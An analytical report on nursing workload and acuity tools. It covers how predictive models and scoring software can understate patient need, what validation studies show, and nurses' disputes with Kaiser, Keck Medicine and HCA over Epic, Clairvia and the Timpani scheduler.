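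In a test on 11,592 nurses' ratings from 42 wards, the model's mean absolute error was 0.078 WTE per patient, or 4.9 percent. For 20 patients, an error of that size is about 1.6 posts, or 7 hours of care a day. The model explained 65 percent of the variance in the ratings, and 95 percent of its predictions were within about 0.21 WTE per patient of the nurses' figure, or 4.2 posts for 20 patients. On average, the predictions were only 0.002 WTE per patient too low.

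The model underestimated high workloads, which that average does not show. It did so most often in the surgical high-care unit and the renal transplant unit, perhaps because it had no data on patients' operations. It also had only each patient's first early warning score, so a patient who deteriorated on the third day looked unchanged. The researchers recommend that anyone using the model as it stands combine it with professional judgment, which might mean adjusting estimates above 1.75 WTE per patient and those for wards with high-care beds.

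The 4.9 percent error excludes the surgical high-care unit and the private patient unit. More than a third of the predictions for these units fell outside the range that held for most wards, so the team left them out and rebuilt the model. Predictions had been too low for surgical high care and too high for private patients. A hospital that used the model on all its wards would probably see a larger average error.

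The test ratings also came from the same wards and years as the training data, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy at other hospitals. The model's target was another tool's score, not observed care. A Brazilian model has the same limitation because Rosa, Vaz and Lucena (2024), in *Nursing workload*, trained it on 43,871 assessments that nurses had made with a different scale. It classified 72 percent correctly.

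### Why the neediest wards fall furthest short

Even a well-calibrated model tends to underestimate the neediest wards. Suppose two wards of 20 patients have the same recorded ages, diagnoses and admission scores, but one needs 1.5 WTE per patient and the other needs 1.9 because its patients have just had major surgery. A model that has only these records must give both wards the same estimate, and its best estimate is 1.7. The model is well calibrated because wards with a prediction of 1.7 need 1.7 on average. But if the hospital staffs both wards to that estimate, the needier ward is four posts short and the other has four too many.

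For a model fitted by least squares, a simple rule gives the average size of the effect:

predicted distance from the average = R² × actual distance from the average

R² is the share of the variance in actual need that the model explains. For a least-squares model, it is also the slope of a line fitted to predicted need against actual need. That slope is the covariance between predicted and actual need divided by the variance of actual need. Because the model's errors are uncorrelated with its predictions, the covariance equals the variance of the predictions, which is R² times the variance of actual need.

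The table applies the rule using the English model's figures, an R² of 0.65 and an average need of 1.64 WTE per patient. It is an illustration rather than a result from the paper, whose model was more complex than a straight line.

| Actual need (WTE per patient) | Average prediction | Error for 20 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1.44 | 1.51 | 1.4 posts too many |
| 1.64 | 1.64 | None |
| 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.4 posts too few |
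| 2.04 | 1.90 | 2.8 posts too few |

In the last row, the ward's need is 0.40 above average, but the prediction is only 0.26 above. The missing 2.8 posts amount to about 12 hours of care a day. Such a ward would be rare, because the study's figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.18 WTE per patient. A ward one standard deviation above the average would be about 1.3 posts short.

Part of the gap may exist because nurses rated some wards too high, in which case a prediction closer to the average may be more accurate. For surgical high care, however, Meredith and colleagues suspect that the model did not adjust enough for acutely ill patients. If a hospital raised every estimate by the same amount to help those patients, it would overstaff other wards. Adding data that distinguish the needier wards, such as data on recent operations, would raise R² and narrow the gap.

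### Predicting cost instead of need

A model can predict its target accurately and still understate need if its developers chose the wrong target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls this label bias and recommends asking whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs.

The checklist's example is a commercial algorithm that many American health systems used to choose patients for care-management programs, which offer extra nursing help and primary care appointments. It did not set hospital staffing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the algorithm predicted patients' future health care costs, which the health systems used as a measure of need. Because of unequal access to care, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients scores that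 were too low for their illnesses.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically for the program. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that an evaluator who checked only the cost predictions would have missed the problem, because those predictions were equally accurate for both groups.

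In October 2019, New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose company Optum sold the tool, to show that there was no problem with it or stop using it. The company defended its product, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). The researchers eliminated 84 percent of the bias by changing the algorithm's target to combine past spending with other measures, according to NYCLU, a civil liberties group in New York.

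If a group of patients has received less nursing than it needed, a workload model trained on the hours of care delivered will underestimate how much nursing the group needs.

### The error in nursing budget formulas

Even when a score is correct, a hospital can employ too few nurses if it makes a mistake in converting care into posts. It has to pay for enough staff to cover leave, sickness and training as well as time on the ward. If *r* is the share of total paid time that staff spend away from patients, the correct formula is:

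total posts = posts needed for care ÷ (1 − *r*)

A common shortcut multiplies the posts needed for care by (1 + *r*) instead of dividing them by (1 − *r*). With 80 posts needed for care and an *r* of 20 percent, the correct total is 100, but the shortcut gives 96 because it adds 16 relief staff without accounting for their leave. The shortcut gives (1 + *r*)(1 − *r*), or 1 − *r*², of the correct total, so the shortfall is *r*², which is 0.36 percent when *r* is 6 percent and 4 percent when *r* is 20 percent.

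In 2026, *Decades-old formula error may be causing hospitals to underbudget nursing staff*, in Becker's Hospital Review, credited the finding to an analysis by Robert Wingo, a nursing informatics specialist. Wingo is a fellow of the Commission for Nurse Reimbursement, a nonprofit that wants to change how nursing is financed. The full argument is in *What the Challenger Disaster and Nurse Staffing Have in Common*, a newsletter essay, not a peer-reviewed study. The essay traces the shortcut to a 1960 monograph that used an absence rate of 6 percent, at which the error is barely noticeable. Textbooks published in 1984 and 2016 warned against the method, but according to the essay, a course for nurse leaders was still teaching it in 2026.

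In the essay's example from the 2026 course, staff are absent for 281.7 of 2,080 paid hours, or 13.5 percent, and the unit needs 47.86 posts for care. The shortcut adds 13.5 percent to that number and gives about 54.3 posts. The correct formula divides it by 0.865, the share of paid hours that staff work, and gives 55.4. Using the shortcut leaves the unit about one post short.

The shortcut is wrong only when the hospital measures absence as a share of total paid time. If it measures absence against time worked, 20 absent posts for every 80 at work is 25 percent, and 80 × 1.25 correctly gives 100. It is also unclear how many hospitals make the mistake. The essay documents it in more than forty publications, which is evidence that nurse managers learned it, but finance departments may do the calculation differently.

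### Patients scored too high

Staff also have a reason to score patients too high (usually called up-coding), because a higher total can get the ward more nurses. Under the 2013 SNCT weights, moving a patient from level 1a to level 1b adds 0.33 posts, so three such changes add about one post to the ward's recommended staffing.

Meredith and colleagues found that nurses on general and high-care wards placed 59.3 percent of patients at level 1b, for stable patients who depend heavily on nurses. The researchers suspect that some of these ratings were too high, and staffing managers at several hospitals told them they had doubts about the accuracy of ward ratings. The high share may also have innocent explanations. Dependent patients may stay longer, so nurses rate them more often, and because the tool was new to the hospital, early mistakes may reflect poor training.

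Up-coding is easiest where nurses choose the level themselves. Meredith and colleagues argue that an automated system would be objective and reduce this bias. The system would prevent a nurse from raising today's rating, but a model trained on inflated ratings would add the average past inflation to every new estimate. It could then overestimate need on an ordinary ward and underestimate it in surgical high care.

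## How well workload scores match need, nurses' judgement and patient outcomes

Late charting can make a workload score too low, and up-coding can make it too high. An evaluator can't detect either error from the score alone and has to compare the score with a reference standard, a separate measurement of how much care the patients needed. Nobody can measure need directly, so researchers use substitutes, most often nurses' judgment. Their studies show that workload scores partly reflect nursing work, but not that the number of nurses calculated from them is right.

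### Substitutes for need

| Reference standard | What agreement would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Observed care time | The tool estimates the care that patients received | On a short-staffed ward, patients receive less care than they need |
| Another workload tool | Both tools rank patients in a similar order | Both may be too low |
| Nurses' judgment | The score matches what staff see at the bedside | Judgments differ between nurses and depend on the staffing they are used to |
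| Missed care | Nurses leave more undone when staffing is below the tool's target | Nurses usually report it themselves |
| Patient harm | The score captures work that affects safety | Falls and deaths have many causes besides a lack of nursing time |

Observed care time is the most direct of these, and its weakness can be partly remedied. The SNCT's weights use observations only from wards that meet a set standard of care quality, which makes the weights less likely to reflect neglect. But observation is slow, and the averages can remain uncertain. In Belgian research cited in Griffiths and colleagues' review of staffing tools, the standard time for helping a patient wash in bed had a 95 percent confidence interval of 7.6 to 21.2 minutes.

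Some validation studies use none of these standards. Dellesjö and colleagues asked ten staff members who had used the Swedish tool to rate the relevance of its 70 items, and on average 95 percent of the ratings were favorable. They also found that, as expected, patients on a medical and stroke ward, many of them disabled, scored higher for basic care than patients on a cardiac ward. A tool that captured only half the work on every ward could produce both results.

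### Tools that agree on the ranking but not the hours

Griffiths and colleagues found 37 relevant studies published from 2008 to 2018, all of them observational. Thirteen developed or adapted a tool, often for a single hospital, and only six gave any evidence on outcomes or costs. When researchers tested a tool by correlating it with another measure, the other measure was nearly always some form of professional judgment.

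Griffiths and colleagues describe a study that applied five systems to the same 256 patients. The systems' results correlated highly, but their estimates ranged from 6.65 to 11.18 hours of care per patient per day. For a ward of 20 patients, that range is 133 to 224 hours a day, a difference of more than seven 12-hour shifts. At most one of the five estimates can be correct, and the correlation cannot be used to determine which.

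Patient outcomes might validate a tool's staffing target if harm rose sharply when staffing fell below it and changed little above it. The review includes three relevant studies. In an American hospital that used a commercial patient classification system, each shift that fell at least eight hours short of the target was associated with a 2 percent higher hazard of death for the patients exposed to it. In an English trust, registered nurse staffing below the SNCT level was associated with a 9 percent higher hazard of death. Mortality was also higher when workload per nurse exceeded the optimal level defined by RAFAELA, a Finnish system.

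The Finnish and English results also showed no point at which extra nurses stopped helping. In Finland, outcomes continued to improve when nurses had less work than the "optimal" amount. In England, the risk of death fell steadily as registered nurse staffing rose, and the trend did not change at the recommended level. The staffing targets may be too low, or more nursing may always help a little. If more nursing always helps, no tool can identify a level at which the benefit ends, and a hospital has to decide how much risk to accept.

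In the American study, mortality was also higher after shifts with unusually many admissions, transfers and discharges, so the classification system may not have allowed enough time for this work.

Staffing a ward for its average need can leave it short on most days, even if the tool measures that average accurately. For example, a ward with 20 patients on four days and 10 on the fifth averages 18, so staffing for 18 leaves it short on four days out of five. Griffiths and colleagues cite evidence that real occupancy is skewed in this direction. Two modeling studies in their review found that the best staffing level was higher than the average requirement. In one, apparent overstaffing saved money overall, partly because the hospital could send spare nurses to short-staffed units.

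Tool development has continued since the review, but Dellesjö and colleagues wrote in 2026 that many acuity tools still lack a validated evidence base.

### Precision of the Safer Nursing Care Tool

Griffiths and colleagues also carried out the first independent evaluation of the SNCT, using a year of ratings from 81 medical and surgical units in four English hospital trusts. They first examined how much the recommended number of posts depends on which days a ward samples. With the minimum sample of 20 days, estimates were precise to within 4.1 percent on average. But the average confidence interval was 2.9 WTE wide, so a ward's estimate could be about one and a half posts too high or too low because of the days it sampled.

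Longer samples make the estimates more precise, but each extra day helps less. Doubling the sample to 40 days narrowed the average interval to 2.1 posts, and even with 180 days, about three in ten units had an interval more than one post wide. This sampling error can make an estimate too high or too low, so it can explain why one ward's estimate is too low but not why many would be.

The study then compared the tool with the judgment of the nurse in charge, who recorded whether the last shift had enough staff for good care and whether nurses had missed any necessary care. The nurses in charge reported enough staff on 78 percent of shifts and missed care on 5 percent. For each hour per patient per day that registered nurse staffing fell below the tool's requirement, the odds of having enough staff were 11 percent lower and the odds of missed care were 14 percent higher.

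These effects are modest for a large shortage. On a ward of 20 patients, one hour less per patient is a loss of 20 hours of nursing a day. If the ward normally had enough staff on 78 percent of shifts, losing those hours would, by the study's figures, lower that share to about 76 percent and raise the share of shifts with missed care from 5 to 5.7 percent. The true link may be stronger, because errors in the daily ratings would make it look weaker in the data.

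For the same gap between actual staffing and the SNCT's requirement, the odds that the nurse in charge reported enough staff were 46 percent lower on surgical wards than on medical or mixed wards. The researchers suggest that surgery creates extra work away from the bedside, such as arranging transport and escorting patients. A surgical ward staffed exactly to the SNCT could therefore still be short of staff, and a model trained to reproduce SNCT ratings, like that of Meredith and colleagues, would have the same problem.

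### Computed scores against nurses' ratings

Womack and colleagues compared Epic's scores with nurses' ratings for 12 weeks in 2018, before the Oregon hospital customized the vendor's rules. The nurses could not see the scores. About four hours into the shift, a charge nurse or another colleague asked each nurse whether her assignment had been appropriate, given the number of patients and the care they required. The team matched 2,521 answers from 454 nurses with the scores at the start of the shift.

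On all six units, nurses with higher workload scores tended to give less favorable answers, but the relationship was weak. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. The strongest was −0.23, in pediatric intensive care, where the score accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in how nurses' answers ranked (−0.23 squared). The correlations in adult acute care (−0.13) and labor and delivery (−0.09) were small enough to be due to chance.

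Part of the explanation is that almost 95 percent of the nurses' answers were favorable, which left little dissatisfaction for the score to predict. Nurses answered aloud to colleagues, in a profession that values coping, so some may have been reluctant to complain. Charge nurses may also have given the hardest assignments to the nurses best able to handle them. The researchers suggest that delayed charting could also have lowered some scores and that the scoring rules may omit some of the nurses' work.

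The study cannot show whether Epic's scores were too low, because cutting every score in half would leave the correlations exactly the same.

The same limitation affects hospitals that compare nurses with one another. *Development of a Nursing Assignment Tool Using Workload Acuity Scores* (Meyer, Fraser and Emeny, 2020) describes a hospital that added up the computed scores of each nurse's patients and used the unit's average to define high, medium and low workloads. This can show that one nurse has a heavier assignment than her colleagues. But if every nurse on the unit has too much work, the average assignment is excessive and still counts as medium.

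Better evidence about the direction of error comes from *Beyond order-based nursing workload* (Chen, Chan and colleagues, 2024), which compared nurses' ratings of patients with software ratings in a 24-bed medical intensive care unit in New York. Both ratings used the same four levels, from low to extreme. The Kronos software counted points for each patient's care orders. The charge nurse chose a level with the nurse caring for the patient. The study covered 9,483 patient-shifts in 2018, counting each patient once per shift.

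| Nurses' rating compared with the software's | Share of patient-shifts |
|---|---|
| Higher | 53% |
| Equal | 42% |
| Lower | 5% |

The two ratings had a correlation of 0.39, and when they differed, the nurses' rating was higher about nine times out of ten. Chen and colleagues conclude that measures based on orders tend to underestimate the workload nurses perceive.

This does not show that the software underestimated patients' needs. Both scales used the same names for their levels, but the number of points required for "high" was a choice. Lowering it would have closed much of the gap without making the software any better at telling patients apart. The hospital also used both ratings to plan staffing, which gave nurses a reason to rate patients higher.

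Some of the difference came from the shift rather than the patient. Nurses gave higher ratings at night, at weekends and when the unit was fuller, even after adjustment for orders and other factors. The nurse-to-patient ratio was similar at those times, but fewer doctors and support staff were available, and Chen and colleagues point out that nurses then have to do other people's work. A score used to set the number of nurses should include this extra work because it takes up their time, but a score meant to describe the patient should not.

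Nurses rated patients in their first 24 hours on the unit about a fifth of a level higher than other patients with similar orders, the largest gap linked to a particular kind of patient. This supports the view that order counts miss some of the work of an admission. Epic's score also uses nursing entries, so the New York result may not apply to it. Hospitals that adjust their own tools can report closer agreement. UCLA Health's *Nurses’ feedback drives evolution of workload acuity tool* reports a match above 80 percent in every annual check.

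An imperfect score can still be more informative than a head count. Hong, Chung and Jo (2023), in *Relationships between Alternative Nurse Staffing Level Measurements and Nurses' Perceptions*, followed 90 nurses at a South Korean hospital for four weeks, using 5,536 patient scores from the national classification system. According to the review *Instruments for Assessing Nursing Care Quality*, measures adjusted for acuity predicted nurses' fatigue and their ratings of care quality better than the nurse-to-patient ratio did. But in Finland, RAFAELA's workload measure was not clearly better than patients per nurse at predicting patient outcomes.

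### Missed care in neonatal intensive care

Two studies led by Heather Tubbs-Cooley examined what predicts whether newborns in intensive care miss some of the nursing they need. The first, *Association of Nurse Workload With Missed Nursing Care* (2019), took place on one 52-bed unit in 2013 and early 2014. It covered 136 nurses and 418 infants over 332 shifts, according to ECRI (2018), a patient safety organization. In all 12 of the study's statistical models, nurses who felt their workload was heavier reported more missed care. Objective measures of workload were also associated with missed care.

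AJMC's *NICU Nurses More Likely to Miss Tasks Due to Increased Workload* (2025) describes a second, much larger study, which covered 257 nurses, 1,468 infants and 5,403 shifts at ten units. About 90 minutes before the end of each shift, nurses rated the mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort of their work on the NASA Task Load Index questionnaire. The combined score averaged 48.4 out of 80. Software separately calculated each infant's acuity every four hours from charted care, such as ventilation, feeding and infusions.

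A higher perceived workload was associated with more missed care on all 17 measures, while caring for two infants instead of one was associated with significantly more missed care on only 2. Each five-point increase in perceived workload raised the odds of missing any care for an infant by a factor of 1.27, so a 15-point increase would roughly double them. The most commonly missed tasks were hourly checks of intravenous lines and assessments of the infant.

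The number of infants per nurse still matters. In both studies, ratios of three or more infants per nurse were associated with worse care, even after adjusting for acuity and for how busy the nurse felt. A nurse with three infants feels busier partly because she has three, so adjusting for how busy she feels removes some of the effect of the ratio, as Tubbs-Cooley and her colleagues point out.

The same nurse rated the workload and reported the missed care, which may also explain why perceived workload was a strong predictor. A nurse who has just skipped several checks is likely to remember the shift as heavy. The rating also comes too late to change that shift's staffing, whereas a computed score is available before the shift starts.

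The results also don't show how well a good acuity score would perform, because nobody had validated the score used in the second study. The researchers want health systems and vendors to test acuity-based staffing tools with bedside nurses before introducing the tools.

### Patient falls

Falls are a useful check on nurses' opinions of staffing because they are observable events. Eileen Lake and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania used 2024 data from 1,269 adult units in 217 American hospitals to compare fall rates with registered nurse hours per patient day and with nurses' assessments of whether staffing was adequate. According to Becker's Hospital Review (2026), nurses' assessments predicted falls better on medical-surgical units, while nurse hours predicted them better in critical care.

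Patients' needs may explain the difference. Almost everyone in critical care needs intensive nursing, so a count of hours captures much of what matters. Needs vary more on a medical-surgical ward, and nurses can take into account differences that a count of hours doesn't measure.

*Associations between rates of unassisted inpatient falls* (Staggs and Dunton, 2013), an older study, is consistent with the finding for medical-surgical units. It analyzed 8,069 units in 1,361 hospitals and found that higher registered nurse staffing was only weakly associated with fewer falls on medical-surgical units.

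Lake's study did not test an acuity tool. Hours per patient day measures the care supplied, not the care patients need, so a good workload score might have matched or outperformed the nurses' judgement. Timing may also have affected the comparison, since nurses may become more critical of staffing after several falls on their ward.

### Whether nurses' judgment is a fair standard

Nurses disagree with one another, as the Swiss ratings collected by Ketzer and colleagues showed, so hospitals and vendors can object that a computed score should not have to match their opinions. Averaging many answers reduces this problem. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* averages nurses' answers on whether their assigned workload is safe, and the hospital averages have a reliability of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect. The paper argues that bedside nurses experience directly how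 well staffing matches patients' needs, including changes in acuity that a count of hours can miss.

Averaging nurses' judgments does not remove a bias that most of them share. Nurses may exaggerate need to get more staff, as those in New York had an incentive to do, but they may also ask for too little. RAFAELA bases its "optimal" workload on nurses' judgments, yet Finnish patients did better when workloads were lighter than that. Griffiths and colleagues consider this consistent with nurses basing their expectations on the staffing they are used to. If so, a score that matches nurses' judgment on a chronically short-staffed ward may still be too low.

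*Cross-Cultural Adaptation and Validation of a Surgical Neonatal Nursing Workload Tool* defines workload as the ratio of demands to available resources. By that definition, a nurse's workload rises when a colleague calls in sick, even though the patients' needs have not changed. Asking nurses how heavy a shift felt is therefore a poor test of a score that estimates patients' needs. A better test is to ask them how much care each patient requires, as the New York hospital and the SNCT do.

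Like nurses' assessments, most workload tools depend partly on subjective judgment. Experts supplied some or all of the task times or weights in many tools, and the first SNCT weights were professional estimates. Griffiths and colleagues used nurses' judgment as the reference standard in their SNCT study because they had found no evidence that any tool was more accurate.

Nurses' judgement is therefore good evidence of a pattern, such as surgical patients or new admissions consistently needing more care than the tool allows for, but weaker evidence of the exact number of nurses a ward should have.

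### Whether adopting a score improves outcomes

No study has convincingly shown that adopting an automated workload score changes patient outcomes. The nearest evidence in the review by Griffiths and colleagues comes from three Australian hospitals that adopted the Nursing Hours per Patient Day method. Several outcomes improved afterwards, including mortality, at an estimated cost of 8,907 Australian dollars per year of life gained. But the method sets minimum hours for each of six types of ward and does not score individual patients every shift. Staffing also increased, which could account for the improvement. The review found no evidence that using any tool improves outcomes when the number of nurses stays the same.

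*Developing a nursing workload intensity staffing model* comes closer because it reports on the introduction of a tool that assigns points to individual patients. Falls per 1,000 patient-days showed a significant downward trend, but nurses' ratings of their assignments barely changed. Their average rating of how equally patients were distributed was 3.7 before the tool and 3.6 afterwards, and their rating of whether assignments took work intensity into account went from 3.4 to 3.5. If the tool reduced falls by making assignments fairer, the nurses' ratings did not reflect it. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the tool's effect from that of other changes, such as a fall-prevention campaign.

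A stronger test would introduce the score on randomly chosen wards and keep total nursing hours the same on the others. Any difference in missed care or harm would then come from how the score distributed nurses, not from how many the hospital employed.

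## Hospitals where nurses say the software understates need

Nurses at three American health systems have publicly challenged the software that influences their staffing. At Kaiser Permanente and Keck Medicine of USC, two California-based systems, they say workload scores leave out part of the care they give. At HCA Healthcare, the country's largest hospital chain, they say a scheduling program puts too few nurses, or too few experienced ones, on a shift. Most of the complaints come from members of one union, National Nurses United (NNU). The hospitals have answered mainly in general terms, and their published replies don't include the tool settings or rosters an outsider would need to check either side's account.

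### Kaiser Permanente and Epic

Kaiser introduced an EHR in its California hospitals in 2004, in partnership with Epic, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*. Kaiser describes Epic's workload scores as a guide to staffing levels. Hwang (2024), in *Risky Business*, an article for the union's magazine, reports that Kaiser nurses say the tool undercounts several kinds of work:

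- Continuous bladder irrigation, in which fluid runs through a catheter to keep blood clots from blocking it. Nurses have to go back to the room often to check on the patient.
- Infusions of immunoglobulin (antibodies from donated blood), which also need close monitoring.
- Preparing chemotherapy for children. Craig Cedotal, a pediatric oncology nurse in Oakland, says that nurses spend many hours preparing and double-checking before the child arrives.
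- Teaching. Deb Quinto Capistrano, a nurse in San Francisco, says she teaches patients from admission onward but gets education points only when they have "an active discharge".

The complaint about teaching would be the easiest to check. Someone with access to a test copy of Kaiser's EHR could enter the same teaching session for two invented patients, one with a discharge order and one without, and compare their points. The complaints about irrigation and immunoglobulin would take longer to check, because Epic's points have no unit of time. Kaiser would have to time the care and see whether these patients score as high as others whose care takes just as long.

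A tool that scores the patients on a unit cannot easily count the work of preparing chemotherapy for a child who has not arrived, so a hospital may have to add those hours separately, for example from the list of booked treatments. Kaiser may already do this, but it has not said so in its public replies.

The nurses give no figures for the missing time. In an invented example, if irrigation took a nurse four minutes every 15 minutes, it would take 3.2 hours of a 12-hour shift. A score that allowed only one hour for it would miss 2.2 hours, less than a fifth of the shift. That error alone would often leave the number of nurses on the unit unchanged, but it could make one nurse's assignment look manageable when it was not. California's minimum nurse-to-patient ratios also limit the damage.

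Becker's Hospital Review's *‘I don’t ever trust Epic to be correct’* includes replies to the article from Epic and Kaiser. Epic's spokesperson said that AI helps nurses finish documentation and messages faster, that nurses' input is central to its development process, and that AI-powered drug checks had helped prevent more than 60 million potentially adverse events in 2023. Kaiser's spokesperson said that Kaiser ensures that its AI tools give correct and unbiased results, and that AI does not replace human assessment. When hundreds of nurses protested outside a Kaiser conference in San Francisco in April 2024, Kaiser told 404 Media that its AI tools "don't make medical decisions".

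None of these statements addresses irrigation, immunoglobulin, chemotherapy or teaching. This may be partly because the union describes its target as AI, so the companies defend AI in general. The workload tool that Womack and colleagues studied in Oregon works by rules and points. A hospital could answer the nurses' complaints by publishing the rules for these four items. Saying that the software makes no medical decisions doesn't answer them, because the nurses' complaint is that it adds up too few points.

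Cathy Kennedy, a president of the union's California affiliate who worked at Kaiser in Roseville, makes a broader claim in a National Nurses United press release. She says the scores understate the acuity of multiple patients in unit after unit every day. The resulting shortage of nurses, she says, makes prompt charting impossible, and late charting keeps the scores low. Kaiser could test part of this claim by measuring charting delays and checking whether they grow on short-staffed shifts, since an EHR normally stores both the time of care and the time of entry.

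### Keck Medicine of USC and Clairvia

Keck Medicine of USC, in Los Angeles, switched to Clairvia around the end of 2023. Its previous system gave examples of patients who belonged at each acuity level and let nurses add reasons for a higher rating. Nurses told Hwang that Clairvia's classifications were much less clear.

An unclear score is also harder to use in an argument with a manager. In *I'm a neurology ICU nurse*, written with Isobel Cockerell for Coda Story, neurology intensive care nurse Michael Kennedy says that after a new acuity score arrived, he and his colleagues could no longer point to a rating of low, medium or high to show that a patient needed a dedicated nurse. He says the new scale ran from "one to infinity", so he was presumably describing a tool other than Clairvia, whose overall score runs from 1 to 5.

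The allegation at Keck concerns resource nurses, who usually have no patients of their own and help colleagues with admissions and emergencies. Allysha Shin, who works in the neurology intensive care unit and sits on the board of the union's California affiliate, says her unit can easily admit six to eight patients in a shift. After the switch, she says, the hospital began cutting resource-nurse hours because the demand calculated by Clairvia did not justify them. She says managers responded to objections by saying they would staff only for the patients present at that moment.

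Clairvia counts time for admissions and discharges only when they happen, which could produce this result. The target is lower while nobody is arriving or leaving, and cutting a resource nurse, who has no assigned patients, is an obvious way to meet it. The target rises again when admissions come, but by then the hospital needs a nurse who is already in the building.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Keck may have configured Clairvia differently from the example in Cerner's help pages. Shin gives no figures for resource-nurse hours before and after the switch. Keck's rosters and admission records from both periods would show whether the hours fell, and how often the unit took several admissions without a resource nurse after the switch.

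When Keck announced Clairvia, nurses had demanded to bargain over it. They wanted a written commitment that bedside nurses would remain responsible for classifying patients, and they were preparing to picket when management issued a memo. According to Hwang, the memo said that only a licensed registered nurse could make the final decision about the hours of care needed.

Hwang describes the memo but does not reproduce its exact wording, which matters because many nurse managers and staffing supervisors are also licensed registered nurses. The sentence as reported would let one of them overrule the bedside nurse, although Shin reads it as giving the decision to bedside nurses. The right to decide how many hours a patient needs also does not guarantee that the hospital will supply them. Shin says that nurses will have to enforce the memo by objecting when Clairvia's level is too low.

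In a statement to Becker's Hospital Review, Keck said that its software helps inform patient acuity, but that a licensed registered nurse's assessment ultimately determines it. Keck also said it gathers feedback from nursing staff throughout implementation. It did not mention resource nurses. Oracle Health, which sells Clairvia, did not respond to the publication's request for comment.

### HCA Healthcare and Timpani

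HCA's Timpani is a scheduling program, not a bedside acuity score. It assigns nurses to shifts before anyone knows who most of the patients will be. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that the program plans staffing 30 days in advance, using workers' preferences and forecasts of demand for care.

HCA and the data company Palantir began building the system in January 2023. HCA managers explained it at a Palantir event that June, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules*. Each nurse has a profile that lists the roles she can fill and the shifts she prefers. The software combines the profiles with a forecast of patient volume and generates a schedule for a manager to review. The managers said that making schedules used to take 10 to 20 hours a month and took one hour with the software.

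A shift could therefore be short of nurses for several reasons. The forecast of patient numbers could be too low, or HCA could have planned too few nurses per expected patient. The forecast could also get the number of patients right but miss how sick they are, since the managers spoke of predicting volume, not acuity. Or the hospital may employ too few nurses to fill the schedule, which no scheduling program can fix. The public complaints do not show which of these causes were involved.

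By October 2026, HCA was using Timpani at roughly 130 of its 190 locations. Wired, a technology magazine, interviewed nurses who said the program routinely schedules too few nurses or too few experienced ones, especially on Sundays. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), a blog's summary of Wired's article, describes the experience of Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida and a union leader. On some recent shifts, all four of her colleagues were junior, and she said she had delayed care for the sickest patients to help those colleagues with milder cases. She also said she had requested 50 specific shifts over four months and that the software gave her different ones more than half the time.

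HCA's spokesperson denied that Timpani is designed to cut staffing at patients' expense. The company says its goal is to have caregivers with the right skills available, that it considers nurses' preferences, and that nursing leaders make the final decisions. Michael Schlosser, an HCA executive, wrote in a July 2026 paper that more than 98 percent of schedules include a mix of skills and experience.

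That figure does not rule out the shifts Retzloff describes. She has ten years' bedside experience, so a shift with her and four junior colleagues could count as a mix. A more useful figure would be the share of shifts on each unit with at least two or three experienced nurses, before and after Timpani was introduced.

HCA also says its nurses get 98 percent of their shift preferences across millions of shifts a year, El Financiero reports. At that rate, a nurse who requested 50 shifts would expect to get 49 of them, but Retzloff reports getting fewer than 25. Her experience may be unusual, or HCA may count a preference for day shifts as met even when the nurse doesn't get the day she wanted.

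An average can also hide how many nurses a problem affects. HCA told Wired that Timpani schedules nurses to work on an average of 1 percent of their requested days off, which nurses call red days. If a nurse requests four red days a month and has an independent 1 percent chance of being scheduled on each, she has a 38 percent chance of working at least one in a year. With ten red days a month, the chance is 70 percent. Lee Barker, a nurse and union leader at an HCA psychiatric center in Missouri, said that essentially every nurse there had worked a red day within a year. If that is accurate, the rate there was probably above HCA's average.

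In his paper, Schlosser credits Timpani with better retention and less reliance on expensive contract nurses. Lower spending on contract nurses is consistent with both accounts, because a hospital needs fewer last-minute replacements if it plans well or if it plans for fewer nurses. Schlosser also leads the work he describes. In *AI at Scale* (2026), an interview series from the health policy organization KFF, he discusses how HCA tests AI and involves nurses from the beginning.

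Some HCA staff like the program. HCA Healthcare's magazine features Kalli Lynch, who coordinates nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit at TriStar Hendersonville. She finds the app easy to use and says it lets nurses enter preferences, see who is working and pick up extra shifts. Her team is small, and HCA chose to publish her view, so it is weak evidence about larger units where nurses are unhappy.

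### Who can change a Timpani schedule

HCA and the nurses disagree most directly about whether a hospital can correct a bad schedule. Nurses told Wired that some local managers could edit schedules at first, but must now send problem shifts to a central team at HCA's headquarters in Nashville. They said the team reviews appeals without speaking to the nurses, and that when it refuses, attempts to swap shifts succeed only about half the time. HCA says nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override a schedule when patients' needs require it.

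The two accounts may describe different things, since a chief nursing officer may have the authority to override a schedule even if the unit's manager cannot edit it. HCA's 2023 presentation described a manager reviewing each schedule, but a manager who reviews a schedule cannot necessarily change it. A log of edits and appeals would show who made changes, how long they took and how often the Nashville team refused.

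The AI Now Institute, a policy research center, published *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) in November 2026. *AI Comes for Nursing* draws on eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states between April and June, and a September workshop with about 60 nurses. El Financiero reports that all of them belonged to NNU. Participants said Timpani had made nurses work six shifts in a row, ignored requests for days off, and in one case left an intensive care shift severely understaffed. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, whom the report calls Luke, said nobody at his center could change the published schedule and that he could reach the Nashville team only through the app.

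The report opens with Susan, a nurse who spends a week looking for someone able to override her schedule. She is a fictional composite of several nurses' experiences, so her story is not an additional case. Wells and Park are more interested in how such tools change nurses' work and who holds power over it than in technical benchmarks, which they argue are too narrow a basis for judging the tools. They did not set out to measure Timpani's accuracy.

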